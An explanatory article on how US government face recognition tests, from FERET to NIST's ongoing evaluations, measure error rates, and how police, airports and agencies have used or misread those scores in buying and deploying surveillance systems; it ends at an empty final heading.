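# Government Face Recognition Tests and What They Teach About Measuring Surveillance Capability

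## What a face recognition test measures

Face recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and go through passport gates. Police use it to identify a face from a crime scene or find wanted people in a crowd. The number of mistakes the software makes depends on the product, the photographs and the settings. Since the 1990s, the US government has run public tests that count those mistakes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, runs the main ones today.

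Anyone can read the results for free. Companies quote them to sell surveillance systems, public bodies use them to choose between products, and legislators have relied on them when deciding what police may do. The public can learn from a published score that a technology fails too often, or that it has become good enough to be dangerous, and a government can use the same score to decide which product to buy. We need to know what the scores mean before we can judge when publishing them serves as a warning and when it mainly helps the people doing the surveillance.

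### From photograph to score

Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist who works on the tests, explained how the software works in a talk, *Face Recognition* (2026). The software finds the face in an image and shifts it into a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template. The software does the same with a second image, compares the two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system reports a match.

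The network learns to make useful templates from examples, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains. Developers feed it pairs of photographs, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (typically tens of millions of them) to raise the score when a pair shows one person and lower it when a pair shows two. After enough pairs, the network can produce templates for faces that were not in the training set, which makes the software useful to people other than its developer.

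Face recognition algorithms don't score similarity on a common scale. Grother gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's 2024 algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another company's 2025 algorithm scored it at 0.4118, and both scores counted as strong matches. A third company's 2014 algorithm scored it at 0.562, which counted as a failed match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) therefore warns against reading a similarity score as the probability that two faces belong to one person. A score is meaningful only relative to a threshold, which the system's owner chooses to suit a policy.

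### Two tasks and four error rates

Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares two images to decide whether they show the same person. A passport gate does this with a traveller's face and passport photograph. Identification, or 1:N matching, searches one new image, the probe, against a stored collection of N known people, the gallery. A gallery might hold every mugshot in a country, or it might be a police watchlist of a few hundred wanted people.

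Each task can go wrong in two ways, which gives four rates. Writing T for the threshold:

- **False match rate (FMR)** = comparisons of two different people that score T or higher ÷ all comparisons of two different people
- **False non-match rate (FNMR)** = comparisons of one person with himself or herself that score below T ÷ all such comparisons
- **False positive identification rate (FPIR)** = searches for people absent from the gallery that return anyone at T or higher ÷ all searches for absent people
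- **False negative identification rate (FNIR)**, or miss rate = searches for people present in the gallery that fail to return the right person at T or higher ÷ all searches for present people

FPIR is a fraction of the searches for people who are not in the gallery, and FNIR is a fraction of the searches for people who are. Neither rate depends on how many people from each group walk past a camera, although those numbers determine how useful the camera is.

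How errors are counted can make a test stricter or more lenient. For FMR, NIST says that each pair should show two different people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, since telling a young man from an old woman is a weak test. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) counted a search as a miss even when the software crashed or failed to find the face. To allow for a reviewer who looks only at the top few candidates, it also counted a search as a miss if the right person ranked lower.

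Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, and the effect can be very large. In the 2018 test, one Microsoft algorithm searched a gallery of 12 million people and failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches, with no threshold applied. With the threshold high enough to hold FPIR to one in a thousand, the same algorithm missed 15.8%. Both figures are correct, so people selling the algorithm and people criticizing it could each accurately quote the one that supports their case.

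Which figure matters depends on the job. A detective with a single photograph from a robbery can set the threshold to zero, ask for the 50 most similar faces and go through them by hand. If the robber is not in the gallery, all 50 are wrong, so FPIR is 100% by design and the person checking has to reject them. A passport office looking for fraud has too many searches to check this way. Grother and colleagues imagined one with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff to review ten cases an hour. It might choose a threshold that gives an FPIR of 2.4%, or 240 alerts a day.

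Scanning a crowd requires a much lower rate of false matches, because the volume of searches is high, reviewers are few and, as NIST points out, hardly anyone in the crowd is on the watchlist. A false match there affects a bystander, whereas at an aircraft gate, where almost every passenger is in the gallery, it is chiefly a problem for the airline.

### Scanning a crowd

Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people in a day and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The software misses 10% of listed people, so it finds 9 of the 10. The other 49,990 people are not on the list, but each has a small chance of setting off an alert.

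| FPIR | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 50 | 9 | about 15% |
| 0.01% | about 5 | 9 | about 64% |

With an FPIR of 0.1%, the software wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 passers-by who are not on the watchlist, but police would still have to stop six or seven people for each wanted person they found. Few forces could staff that for long, and the public might not accept it. At 0.01%, police would stop fewer than two people for each wanted person found, so a tenfold fall in FPIR can make an unusable crowd scan usable.

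Both rows of the table assume a miss rate of 10%. This matters because a force could also get fewer false alerts by raising the threshold on its existing software, but it would then miss more of the people it was looking for. To move from the top row to the bottom one, it needs better software, cameras or photographs. Public tests show improvements of this kind.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd. If 100 walked past instead of 10, the software with an FPIR of 0.1% would produce 90 true alerts and the same 50 false ones, so about 64% of alerts would be correct. This makes it risky to compare a laboratory error rate with a figure from the street. In *About Face*, a survey of face datasets, Raji and Fried (2021) contrasted a 0.2% failure rate that NIST announced in 2018 with a report that 81% of the suspects flagged by the Metropolitan Police's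 system in London were the wrong people, as evidence that face recognition is not a solved problem. Part of the gap arises because NIST's figure is a share of searches for people who are in the gallery, while the London figure is a share of alerts. In the top row of the table, 85% of alerts are wrong even though the software errs on only one unlisted passer-by in a thousand. Raji and Fried's wider point, that high benchmark scores do not establish how well a system works in use, does not depend on this comparison.

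### Why a longer list brings more false alerts

The crowd example assumed a value for FPIR. FPIR usually rises as the gallery grows, because every added face is another chance of a false match.

The simplest model treats a search as N separate comparisons, each independent of the others. A single comparison with the wrong person avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. All N comparisons must avoid one for the search to come back empty, and the chance of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains:

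FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

An FMR that works well for unlocking a phone can be far too high for searching a national database. Biometric Update, a trade news site, gives one in a million as the default setting in NIST's verification results, and Apple claims roughly the same rate for unlocking a phone with Face ID. At that rate, the formula gives an FPIR of about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 people. For 12 million people it gives more than 99.99%, so almost every search for an absent person would return somebody, and the average such search would return 12 wrong people. Holding FPIR to 0.1% with a gallery that size would require an FMR of about one in 12 billion.

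When N × FMR is small, the formula simplifies to FPIR ≈ N × FMR. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps a list of 500 known cheats and uses software with an FMR of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching someone on the list, so with 10,000 visitors a day, staff can expect five false alerts. They could handle those by taking another photograph or looking at the visitor's car and companions.

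Real systems can depart from this model. Some developers adjust each score using the other scores in the gallery. Others arrange the gallery as an index or a graph so that a search doesn't require all N comparisons. With some of these designs, FPIR stays roughly flat as the gallery grows, and the formula greatly overestimates it. The risk of a false match also differs between people. FMR varies with sex, age and ancestry, and someone whose identical twin is in the gallery will almost certainly cause a false match however short the list is. The formula helps explain why a verification result cannot stand in for a search result, but measuring a particular product's FPIR requires running searches and counting those that return false matches. NIST therefore tests the two tasks separately.

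### An algorithm, a system and a deployment

All of these rates describe software, but a police force or an airport uses that software with a camera and usually a human operator. A test can examine an algorithm on stored images, a whole system with volunteers, or a system in actual use, and results from one setting do not necessarily hold in another.

NIST mostly tests algorithms. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps secret from them and records the output without examining how the software works. This allows NIST to compare algorithms fairly, over far more searches than any staged trial could manage. In 2018 Grother and colleagues reported on 127 algorithms tested under common conditions. But such tests omit much of the real setting. The 2018 report left out automated border gates with live travellers, the accuracy of human reviewers, and recognition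 from video, which NIST tested separately. By June 2026 Grother was prepared to say that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. Even then he listed twins, partly covered faces and deliberate attacks as exceptions. Tests on stored images can check most of those conditions one by one, but they can't measure how often the conditions hold at a particular street corner.

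The US Department of Homeland Security tests whole systems with volunteers at its Biometric Technology Rallies. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes the 2022 rally, in which 575 people walked past cameras in small groups while others went by in adjacent lanes. Each camera system had to supply a single best photograph of each participant, and matching software then had to identify the person in it. The top system correctly identified 97.4% of people in groups of two, the median system 93% and the worst 64.4%. The department traced about 97% of the errors to the cameras and only 3% to the algorithms, so a buyer who looked only at algorithm rankings would have missed the source of most errors. The volunteers also knew where to walk, and a wanted man who keeps his head down is harder to identify.

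There is much less public evidence about systems in actual use. When the Bipartisan Policy Center surveyed the field, using results up to April 2023, no independent body was testing deployed systems across a range of settings and publishing the results. Vendors said they ran such tests with their customers, but they often kept the results private. Accuracy in actual use is also hard to measure, because an operator can count false alerts but can't count the listed people the system missed, unless volunteers whose faces are on the list walk through the crowd.

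Grother describes a police investigation as a system made of an algorithm and a human, with a false alarm rate that depends on both. Training, fatigue and time pressure affect the human's performance. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a human check may miss the software's mistakes, because the software is often more accurate than the human and its errors tend to come on the hardest faces. So neither a low error rate for the algorithm nor a promise that an officer reviews every match puts a limit on how many people the police wrongly stop.

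### What NIST can and cannot decide

NIST has no power to approve or forbid face recognition products, and it sets no pass mark for them. Its 2018 report includes a notice that naming a product does not imply recommendation or endorsement, and Grother told his 2026 audience that the benchmarks measure absolute and relative performance and are neither certification nor procurement. Others, such as buyers, courts or legislatures, have to decide whether one false alert per thousand passers-by is tolerable.

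NIST does advise users, however. Grother and colleagues told them to prefer the most accurate algorithm, other things being equal, and said that some developers' products should not be deployed at all. They also suggested that buyers check whether their installed software predated the recent gains and ask suppliers for the latest version. Following this sensible advice spares people from mistaken stops. In the crowd example, lowering the FPIR from 0.1% to 0.01% means that about 45 fewer bystanders a day set off a false alert.

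It also leaves the operator with a camera worth using. None of the four error rates reflects who is on the watchlist or how they got there. The software would get the same score whether the nine people it correctly picked out of the crowd were suspects in a string of robberies or the organisers of a protest.

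## The first US government tests, 1993 to 2006

The US government began testing face recognition because it wanted to use it. In September 1993 the Defense Department's counterdrug technology programme started paying for a three-year project called Face Recognition Technology (FERET). The money went through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, and the Army Research Laboratory ran the technical work. Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996) wrote in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* that the aim was software to assist "security, intelligence, and law enforcement personnel". P. Jonathon Phillips, then at the Army laboratory, later co-wrote the official reports on the tests of 2000, 2002 and 2006.

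Proposed uses of face recognition included searching mugshots with a surveillance photograph or an artist's sketch, watching airports and border crossings for particular people, and logging each appearance of a person in surveillance video. FERET concentrated on two tasks. For the "electronic mug book", software would pick out the 20 or so most similar faces and a trained officer would make the final decision. The other task was to spot a few smugglers or terrorists among the many strangers passing a doorway or an airport jetway. Over the next decade, the mug book became a working police tool, while most attempts to scan a crowd failed.

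### A shared set of photographs

Before FERET, nobody could tell which laboratory had the best algorithm. Each laboratory took its own photographs, usually of fewer than 50 people, under conditions that suited its research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had about 7,500 images, all taken from the front under controlled lighting with the eyes in a fixed position. The University of Southern California used only about 100 images, but some showed people with their heads turned. If MIT had reported the higher score, the reason might have been that its photographs were easier.

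FERET paid George Mason University to build a common collection of face images. Photographers used 35 mm colour film under semi-controlled conditions, and the university converted the pictures to greyscale images 256 pixels wide by 384 high. Each person received a permanent number so staff could link pictures of them taken months apart. By August 1996 the collection held 14,126 images of 1,199 people, including 365 sets of images of people photographed again on a different day. These repeat sets mattered because photographs from different days are much harder to match than photographs from one sitting.

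The Army laboratory gave researchers part of the collection to develop their software and kept the rest secret for testing. In the first test, in August 1994, algorithms searched a gallery of 317 people using new photographs that differed in date, lighting, scale or pose. Separate tests checked whether the software could reject people who were not in the gallery and how well it recognized people whose heads were turned. The gallery grew to 831 people in March 1995 and 1,196 in September 1996.

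*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes a fixed protocol, built on the one from September 1996, that made the scores comparable. Developers had to finish training their software before the test began. The software then compared every image in one set with every image in another and returned a similarity score for each pair, without knowing which images showed the same person. The testers could decide afterwards which images to treat as the gallery and which as probes, so they could measure from a single run how much accuracy fell when the lighting changed or a year passed between images. They also had to avoid making the test so easy or so hard that every algorithm got about the same score and couldn't be ranked, which they called the "three bears" problem.

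Reusing the same photographs allowed researchers to measure progress over several years. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) compared a well-known 1993 method with the University of Southern California's 1997 entry. The newer method's error rate was about a third lower, even though it had to locate the eyes itself, while the older method was given their positions.

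FERET's managers went ahead with real-time demonstration systems partly because of the March 1995 scores.

### Testing products for sale

By 2000, dozens of face recognition products were on the market, and government agencies kept asking the counterdrug office which ones worked. The office responded with the first Face Recognition Vendor Test, co-sponsored by DARPA and the National Institute of Justice. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000*, Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001) complained that vendors and customers were quoting outstanding accuracy figures without knowing how they had been obtained. They also warned readers not to use the results as a buyer's guide by simply picking the top performer from a graph.

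The sponsors nevertheless expected the results to influence purchases. According to the entry form, which Blackburn and colleagues printed in an appendix, government agencies would use them as "a major factor" in future procurement or development. Companies could quote their scores in product literature if they linked to the full report and stated that the government did not endorse any system.

The next test came in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The USA Patriot Act, passed that autumn, required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies. Sixteen organizations sponsored or supported the test, including the FBI, the Secret Service and agencies from Australia, Canada and Britain. Ten companies brought their systems to a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia, and eight of them took the main test, which used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's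 archive of Mexican visa applications.

| Test | Images | People in largest search | Comparisons | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, September 1996 | 3,813 | 1,196 | about 14.5 million | 72 hours |
| Vendor test, 2000 | 13,872 | 1,196 | about 192 million | 72 hours |
| Vendor test, 2002 (main part) | 121,589 | 37,437 | about 15 billion | 264 hours |

In 2002, leading systems set to a false match rate of one in a thousand wrongly rejected about 20% of photo pairs that showed the same person. That was poor by later standards, but error rates on comparable experiments had halved in two years. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by about six percentage points for every tenfold increase in gallery size, much less than the model of N independent comparisons predicts. It also fell by about five points for each year between the two photographs. The systems recognised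 men more easily than women, and older people more easily than younger ones.

The results most relevant to street surveillance came from a smaller set of photographs taken indoors and outdoors. Phillips and colleagues found that the better systems coped with ordinary changes in indoor lighting, but that accuracy dropped sharply outdoors, even when both pictures were taken on the same day. Using video clips instead of still photographs did not help the leading systems. The testers also measured watchlist searches in depth for the first time in the series. They used lists of up to 3,000 people and found that detection got worse as the list grew.

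According to NIST's web page *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002*, the vendor tests were meant to help government and law enforcement agencies decide "where and how facial recognition technology can best be deployed". This wording implies that the technology will be deployed somewhere, but an agency that read the outdoor results carefully would have had good reason not to use it on the street.

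### Trials in streets and airports

Some cities and airports had already started their own trials. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried face recognition on the Super Bowl crowd in January 2001 without telling the fans, and that summer they began using it in Ybor City, an entertainment district. The software came from Visionics, which had been tested in 2000 and later merged into Identix. Washington Technology's *Tampa, Fla., police to phase out facial recognition software* (2003) valued the first contract at $30,000, and Nextgov's *Performance flogs Tampa facial tech* (2003) described the city's use of the software as free.

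Jay Stanley and Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposed the system, obtained the police logs under Florida's open-records law. *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002) reported that operators recorded 14 possible matches on four days in July 2001, and that all 14 were wrong, including two that matched a man with a woman. The police stopped using the system that August and chose not to renew the contract two years later. They had made no identifications or arrests with the system.

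This is evidence about the whole system more than about the algorithm. Operators had to zoom in on each face by hand, and on one busy night an operator captured 457 faces from an estimated 125,000 visitors. Even if one visitor in a thousand had been on the police list, those 457 faces would on average have included fewer than one listed person. Stanley and Steinhardt also thought the police might have raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, which would have made a true match even less likely. A perfect algorithm might have caught nobody on most nights, but Tampa was still right to conclude that the system was no use to it.

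Performance may not have been the only reason for stopping. Joseph Atick, the head of Identix, suggested to Nextgov that the newly elected mayor had responded to privacy complaints. A police spokesman denied this and said the contract had simply come up for renewal.

Virginia Beach, Virginia, bought its face recognition system because of a trial for the police in the summer of 2002. The software matched faces in a crowd to stored images 87% of the time, according to American City and County's *Faces In The Crowd*. That figure did not cover false alarms. After the trial, the city connected face recognition to cameras on its beachfront.

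False alarms turned out to be the problem. A police officer told Thomas Frank of USA Today that the system sounded up to 300 alarms a night, sometimes for a face printed on a T-shirt. The police had set the threshold low to compensate for poor camera images. After the first year, officers had gone out on an alert only twice and found nobody they wanted, yet the Los Angeles Times, in *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*, quoted the deputy police chief as saying "the system works". The city took several years to decide to shut the system down, and did so in 2006 without having made a single arrest with it, as Frank (2007) reported in *Local agencies test sites for ID software*.

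Logan airport in Boston, where two of the planes hijacked on September 11 took off, ran a better experiment. Volunteers whose photographs were in the gallery walked through security checkpoints, so the airport could count misses as well as false alarms. Over about three months in 2002, two competing systems caught the volunteers 153 times and missed them 96 times, a miss rate of 39%. One system did much worse at first because its photographs were blurred, and the testers replaced them. An independent contractor called the number of false alarms "excessive" and found that watching the alerts was so tiring that each workstation needed at least two people. The airport kept the contractor's report confidential until the ACLU (2003) obtained it through a public records request. Airport officials had planned to decide after the trial whether to install either system permanently, according to Kiosk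 Marketplace's *Logan to test biometrics systems* (2002). By September 2003 they were preparing to adopt other technologies they had tested, such as infrared cameras to detect intruders.

Palm Beach airport in Florida had even worse results. Its system missed enrolled employees 503 times out of 958, or 53%, and had trouble with glasses, according to the ACLU's *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport*.

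In these cases, measurement slowed the adoption of face recognition because the results were bad and the buyers were free to decline. Tampa could let its contract lapse, and Logan had committed only to a trial. False alarms also took up operators' time, which gave them a reason to stop even if they didn't share the ACLU's worries about privacy. Stanley and Steinhardt, who were critics of the technology, cited two of the government tests as evidence that it performed poorly even under good conditions.

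But poor accuracy held back only particular products and uses. Fresno airport in California dropped one company's system over its accuracy and installed a rival's, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Airport Switches Face-Recognition Systems Over Accuracy Concerns* (2002). Atick said that Identix would stop pursuing street surveillance and concentrate on security checkpoints and borders. In Pinellas County, near Tampa, sheriff's deputies photographed people with their consent, searched millions of arrest photographs for matches and reviewed about 20 candidates themselves. Frank reported 254 arrests since 2004 of people with outstanding warrants. Deputies were using the kind of mug book search that FERET had tested, now from a patrol car, and its success gave the county good reason to keep it.

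### The 2006 test and the twentyfold claim

NIST ran its next vendor test in 2006. Companies sent in compiled programs for NIST to run on its servers, instead of bringing their own computers as they had before. The test followed the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a government-backed research project that aimed to cut errors to a tenth of their 2002 level.

The best algorithms beat that target. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, the false non-match rate (which the testers called the false reject rate) had fallen from 20% in 2002 to 1%, although the two figures come from different photographs. The table shows the 2002 figure and the best result on each of three sets of photographs from 2006. The ranges cover the middle half of the results the testers got when they divided each set into smaller ones.

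| Test and photographs | Average pixels between the eyes | False non-match rate at an FMR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, visa photographs | 75 | about 20% |
| 2006, the same visa photographs | 75 | 2.4–2.7% |
| 2006, new photographs, controlled lighting | 400 | 0.6–1.5% |
| 2006, new photographs, uncontrolled lighting | 190 | 10.3–13.0% |

The visa photographs allow the fairest comparison. Toshiba's algorithm did best on them but was inconsistent on the other sets, and four more algorithms had error rates of around 5%. Phillips and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone had reduced errors by a factor of four to six, and attributed the rest of the gain to sharper images and more consistent lighting. The new photographs also had the advantage of being taken closer together. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009), a journal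 version of the report, gives the longest gap between two pictures of the same person as eight months, compared with up to three years for the visa photographs.

So an agency with an old collection of small photographs could expect a large improvement from new software alone, but not a twentyfold one. Accuracy also improved substantially under the kind of lighting that had troubled the street trials. When one of the two photographs was taken in uncontrolled lighting, the best systems now made fewer errors than leading systems had made in 2002 with controlled lighting in both. But these were still photographs of people facing the camera, and the 2009 paper made clear that the test was not designed to measure systems in operation.

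The testers also compared the software with people. They showed 26 undergraduates 80 pairs of faces for two seconds each and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Three of the seven algorithms did at least as well as the students at every threshold compared. This is weak evidence about how a trained officer with more time would do, because the students had only two seconds to judge strangers' faces and the testers measured them at false match rates no lower than 5%, fifty times the rate in the table.

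NIST later made a separate twentyfold claim, about the fall in failed searches between 2014 and 2018.

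## NIST's continuing test and its use by buyers

The tests of 2000, 2002 and 2006 had closing dates, and a company that missed one had to wait years for the next test. NIST now runs its face recognition tests year-round. NIST (2019) announced that it would update its search results continuously from that autumn, and it also updates its verification table continuously. Buyers can look up scores for hundreds of algorithms, and a company can get a new rank to advertise up to three times a year.

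### How a company enters

Companies, universities and research institutes from any country may enter for free, but not anonymously. They first sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. Under the January 2021 version, applicants mail the signed paper form with their business cards attached, and NIST rejects anyone who writes from a generic email address such as Gmail.

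Next, the company adapts its software to an interface that NIST specifies in the C++ programming language. The interface is a fixed list of commands, such as making a template from an image or searching a gallery, so NIST can run every entry in the same way. The company compiles its readable code into machine instructions, encrypts the result and sends it to NIST. NIST promises to protect the software as a trade secret, use it only for the test and share it only with permission. This lets companies compete without revealing how their algorithms work.

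NIST's secret test images are mostly mugshots and photographs from visa applications and border crossings. Keeping them secret stops developers from earning a good score by memorising them.

In 2018 developers received private technical feedback after each of two rounds. The current rule, in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), allows one submission every four calendar months on the main tracks. This limit makes it hard for a company to submit dozens of slight variations and keep whichever happens to suit the secret images.

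NIST tells each company its result and publishes it under the company's name. A company can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software, so it can't see its score before deciding whether to take part. The company may use the result for its own purposes if it adds a notice that NIST does not endorse the product.

Buyers still have to be careful with the test results. Companies can submit software they don't sell, and the 2018 entries were prototypes from company laboratories, so a police force may buy something different from what was tested. A company that expects to do badly can also stay out. Grother and colleagues noted in 2018 that a number of companies claiming to have face recognition had not taken part.

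### Twentyfold for detectives, sixfold for crowds

NIST's claim of a twentyfold improvement came from repeating an old test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother and Ngan, 2014) compared algorithms that companies had submitted in October 2013 with those from 2010. Progress over those three years was modest, with the Japanese company NEC cutting its misses by about 30% and the other active developers cutting theirs by around 10%. In 2018 NIST repeated the 2013 searches with new algorithms and the same gallery size of 1.6 million people.

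| What counts as a miss | Best in October 2013 | Best in June 2018 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | about 19-fold |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | about 18-fold |
| Right person not returned above threshold, at an FPIR of 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.6% | about 6-fold |

The twentyfold figure applies to a detective reviewing a list of candidates by hand. For tasks that need a strict threshold, such as scanning a crowd, the improvement was about sixfold. That is still a very large gain in less than five years, but quoting the twentyfold figure in a debate about street cameras would overstate the improvement by a factor of about three.

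The gains came from neural networks, which had replaced or absorbed the older methods. At least 28 developers now had an algorithm that beat the best one of 2013, so an agency could benefit without buying from the top developer.

The main 2018 test was much larger than the repeat, using 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Which algorithm was most accurate depended heavily on the task. Microsoft's was the best at ranking the right person first in a gallery of 12 million, but at an FPIR of 0.1% it missed 15.8% of matches, compared with 10.7% for an entry called SIAT-1. In one scenario, some algorithms failed on more than half of their searches, while the leaders failed on a few in a thousand.

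Accuracy kept improving after that. In 2018, at least 10% of images produced scores so weak that a human had to separate true matches from false ones, even though the right person often ranked first. By September 2019, NIST put that share at 5% or more. For verification, a chart in Grother's *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (2025) shows the false non-match rate (FNMR) falling from 28% to under 0.2% at a false match rate of one in a million. The version in his 2026 talk follows one American company, Rank One Computing (now ROC), from 2017 onwards. He used it to warn agencies against keeping old software.

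Middling products have improved too. In March 2026 the verification table held more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The company Iris ID ranked 112th in its best category, comparing one border photograph with another, and its algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. In 2006 the best algorithms in the world had about the same rejection rate on good photographs, but at a false match rate a thousand times higher. The comparison is rough because the photographs differ, but it gives an idea of the accuracy a buyer can now get from a company outside the top hundred.

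In June 2026 Grother demonstrated the same progress with his own face. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of himself. The photographs that returned his portrait in first place with a high score included one from 2014 in full profile and one from 2007 with his head tilted by 55 degrees. In a similar demonstration with algorithms from about 2023, the largest head turn among his successful examples was 60 degrees. Photographs of one man don't give an error rate, but they show that algorithms can now find a person from a picture in full profile or with the head sharply tilted.

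### The State Department keeps its supplier

In June 2018 the State Department's consular office, which issues passports and visas, announced that it would give IDEMIA, a French company, a new contract without full and open competition. IDEMIA already screened more than 30 million applicants a year for the office. The department had to justify the decision in writing. Its justification, quoted in Biometric Update's *US Dept of State intends to award IDEMIA with facial recognition contract*, described IDEMIA's product as "the most accurate non-Russian or Chinese software" in NIST's test.

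A US agency cited a NIST rank as a reason to buy, after ruling out some suppliers, but the rank may not have decided the purchase. The department also argued that IDEMIA was the only known contractor with the necessary experience and integrated software. The department held about 360 million templates in IDEMIA's proprietary format, and a new supplier would have had to recreate them all. An agency in that position has strong reasons to keep its supplier, and it can use a good test result to justify doing so.

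The department probably relied on verification results. Three months earlier, IDEMIA had announced that it ranked first of 33 competitors at one-to-one matching of selfies and webcam pictures. NIST did not publish its 2018 search results until November. If the department was using IDEMIA to search its archive for people who had applied before under other names, it was citing a score for a different task.

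The State Department cited NIST's test results to explain why it did not need to invite any other suppliers. This is an odd use of the results, because NIST publishes them so that buyers can compare many suppliers.

The 360 million templates also show why good advice from NIST can be hard to follow. In 2018, Grother and colleagues saw no prospect of a standard template, because each company's format contains trade secrets. An agency that has kept its original photographs can always convert them again for use with a better algorithm, but it has to pay for the work and keep the service running in the meantime.

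### Simulating an airport gate

NIST built a test around the border agency's work. In late 2018 the United States began a pilot at airports in which a camera photographs each passenger at the aircraft door and software searches a gallery of the people expected on that flight. A match lets the passenger board without showing a boarding pass and lets the government record that a visa holder has left the country.

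Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated the process in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, with support from US Customs and Border Protection. They built a gallery for each of 567 imaginary flights, with photographs of 420 people taken when they entered the country. They then searched the galleries with 132,931 photographs from actual departures. They set the threshold so that one in 3,333 people not on the passenger list would get through. A second simulation used galleries of 42,000 people to represent a security checkpoint for the whole airport.

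The table gives results for four of the 29 algorithms, with one stored photograph of each traveller.

| Algorithm and date of submission | Travellers missed, gallery of 420 | Flights with nobody missed, out of 567 | Travellers missed, gallery of 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010, February 2021 | 0.13% | 428 | 0.61% |
| IDEMIA-008, March 2021 | 0.15% | 422 | 0.49% |
| CloudWalk-HR-000, February 2021 | 0.18% | 393 | 0.43% |
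| NEC-003, October 2018 | 1.29% | 66 | 1.78% |

NEC supplied the matching software the government was using. Its 2018 algorithms had been broadly the best at searching large collections of mugshots and were still in the top five on that test in 2021. On the poorer photographs taken at airports, they did worse than a Microsoft algorithm of the same age and made about ten times as many errors as the leading algorithm. An airport that chose its software from the mugshot rankings would have picked NEC and got mediocre results.

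The comparison puts NEC at a disadvantage because its algorithm was more than two years old, and NIST assumed that the company had improved it since. Even the older algorithm was accurate enough to meet the target Congress set in 2007 of verifying 97% of travellers' departures, which allows about 12 misses on a flight of 420. On average, NEC's algorithm would miss five or six people on such a flight and the leading algorithm would miss fewer than one. Anyone missed could try the camera again.

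Using more photographs of each traveller also reduced errors, though less than better software did. With an average of six earlier photographs per traveller, the leading algorithm recognised every passenger on 545 of the 567 flights, and at least 18 developers had an algorithm that recognised more than 99.5% of travellers. The extra photographs cut the miss rate of NEC's 2018 algorithm only from 1.29% to 0.99%. An agency that already holds years of border photographs can therefore reduce its errors without changing supplier, but it may gain less than it would by switching.

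The simulation had limits as a predictor of performance at a real gate. NIST didn't know which camera had taken each picture, or where and when, so it could not replay actual flights. NIST had planned to get operational images and the operational algorithm in 2019, but the plan fell through for several reasons, including the pandemic.

Even so, the report did much more than rank algorithms. Grother and colleagues advised agencies to write contracts that let them replace their algorithms as better ones appeared. That advice presupposes that the government will photograph passengers at the gate.

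### The winners were often not the suppliers

In 2019, most of the companies at the top of NIST's tables were not selling to the US government, so rank did not decide purchases. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*, which summarised an article in Wired, reported that six Russian and Chinese companies led the verification table. Microsoft came first for searches, followed by three more companies from those two countries. Biometric Update's *IDEMIA's latest facial recognition algorithm with strong NIST test results now available* noted that several of the top performers of 2018 were not approved to supply the US government.

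Meanwhile, two large American companies were selling face recognition to local police without having entered the test, so departments that bought from them had no NIST score to consult. Amazon said it couldn't separate its software from its cloud computing service. IBM was working with NIST on accuracy across demographic groups while it decided whether to take part.

Sellers nevertheless believed the scores mattered. "Federal agencies don't make buying decisions without checking with NIST," said Benji Hutchinson, who ran NEC's federal business in the United States. The chief executive of Ever AI, an American start-up, said the results had brought a steady stream of customers and interest from government agencies. A scientist at Yitu, the Chinese company with the best verification scores, said that customers in China and abroad asked about the test.

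These claims come from people with something to sell, and a steady stream of enquiries may not have led to many contracts. But the claims are more consistent with the low overlap than they seem. A federal buyer that rules out foreign suppliers and wants to keep its current contractor can still check that the contractor has a good score. The State Department's wording suggests that it did this. In that kind of purchase, a good score mainly helps companies that are already eligible.

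### First place in something

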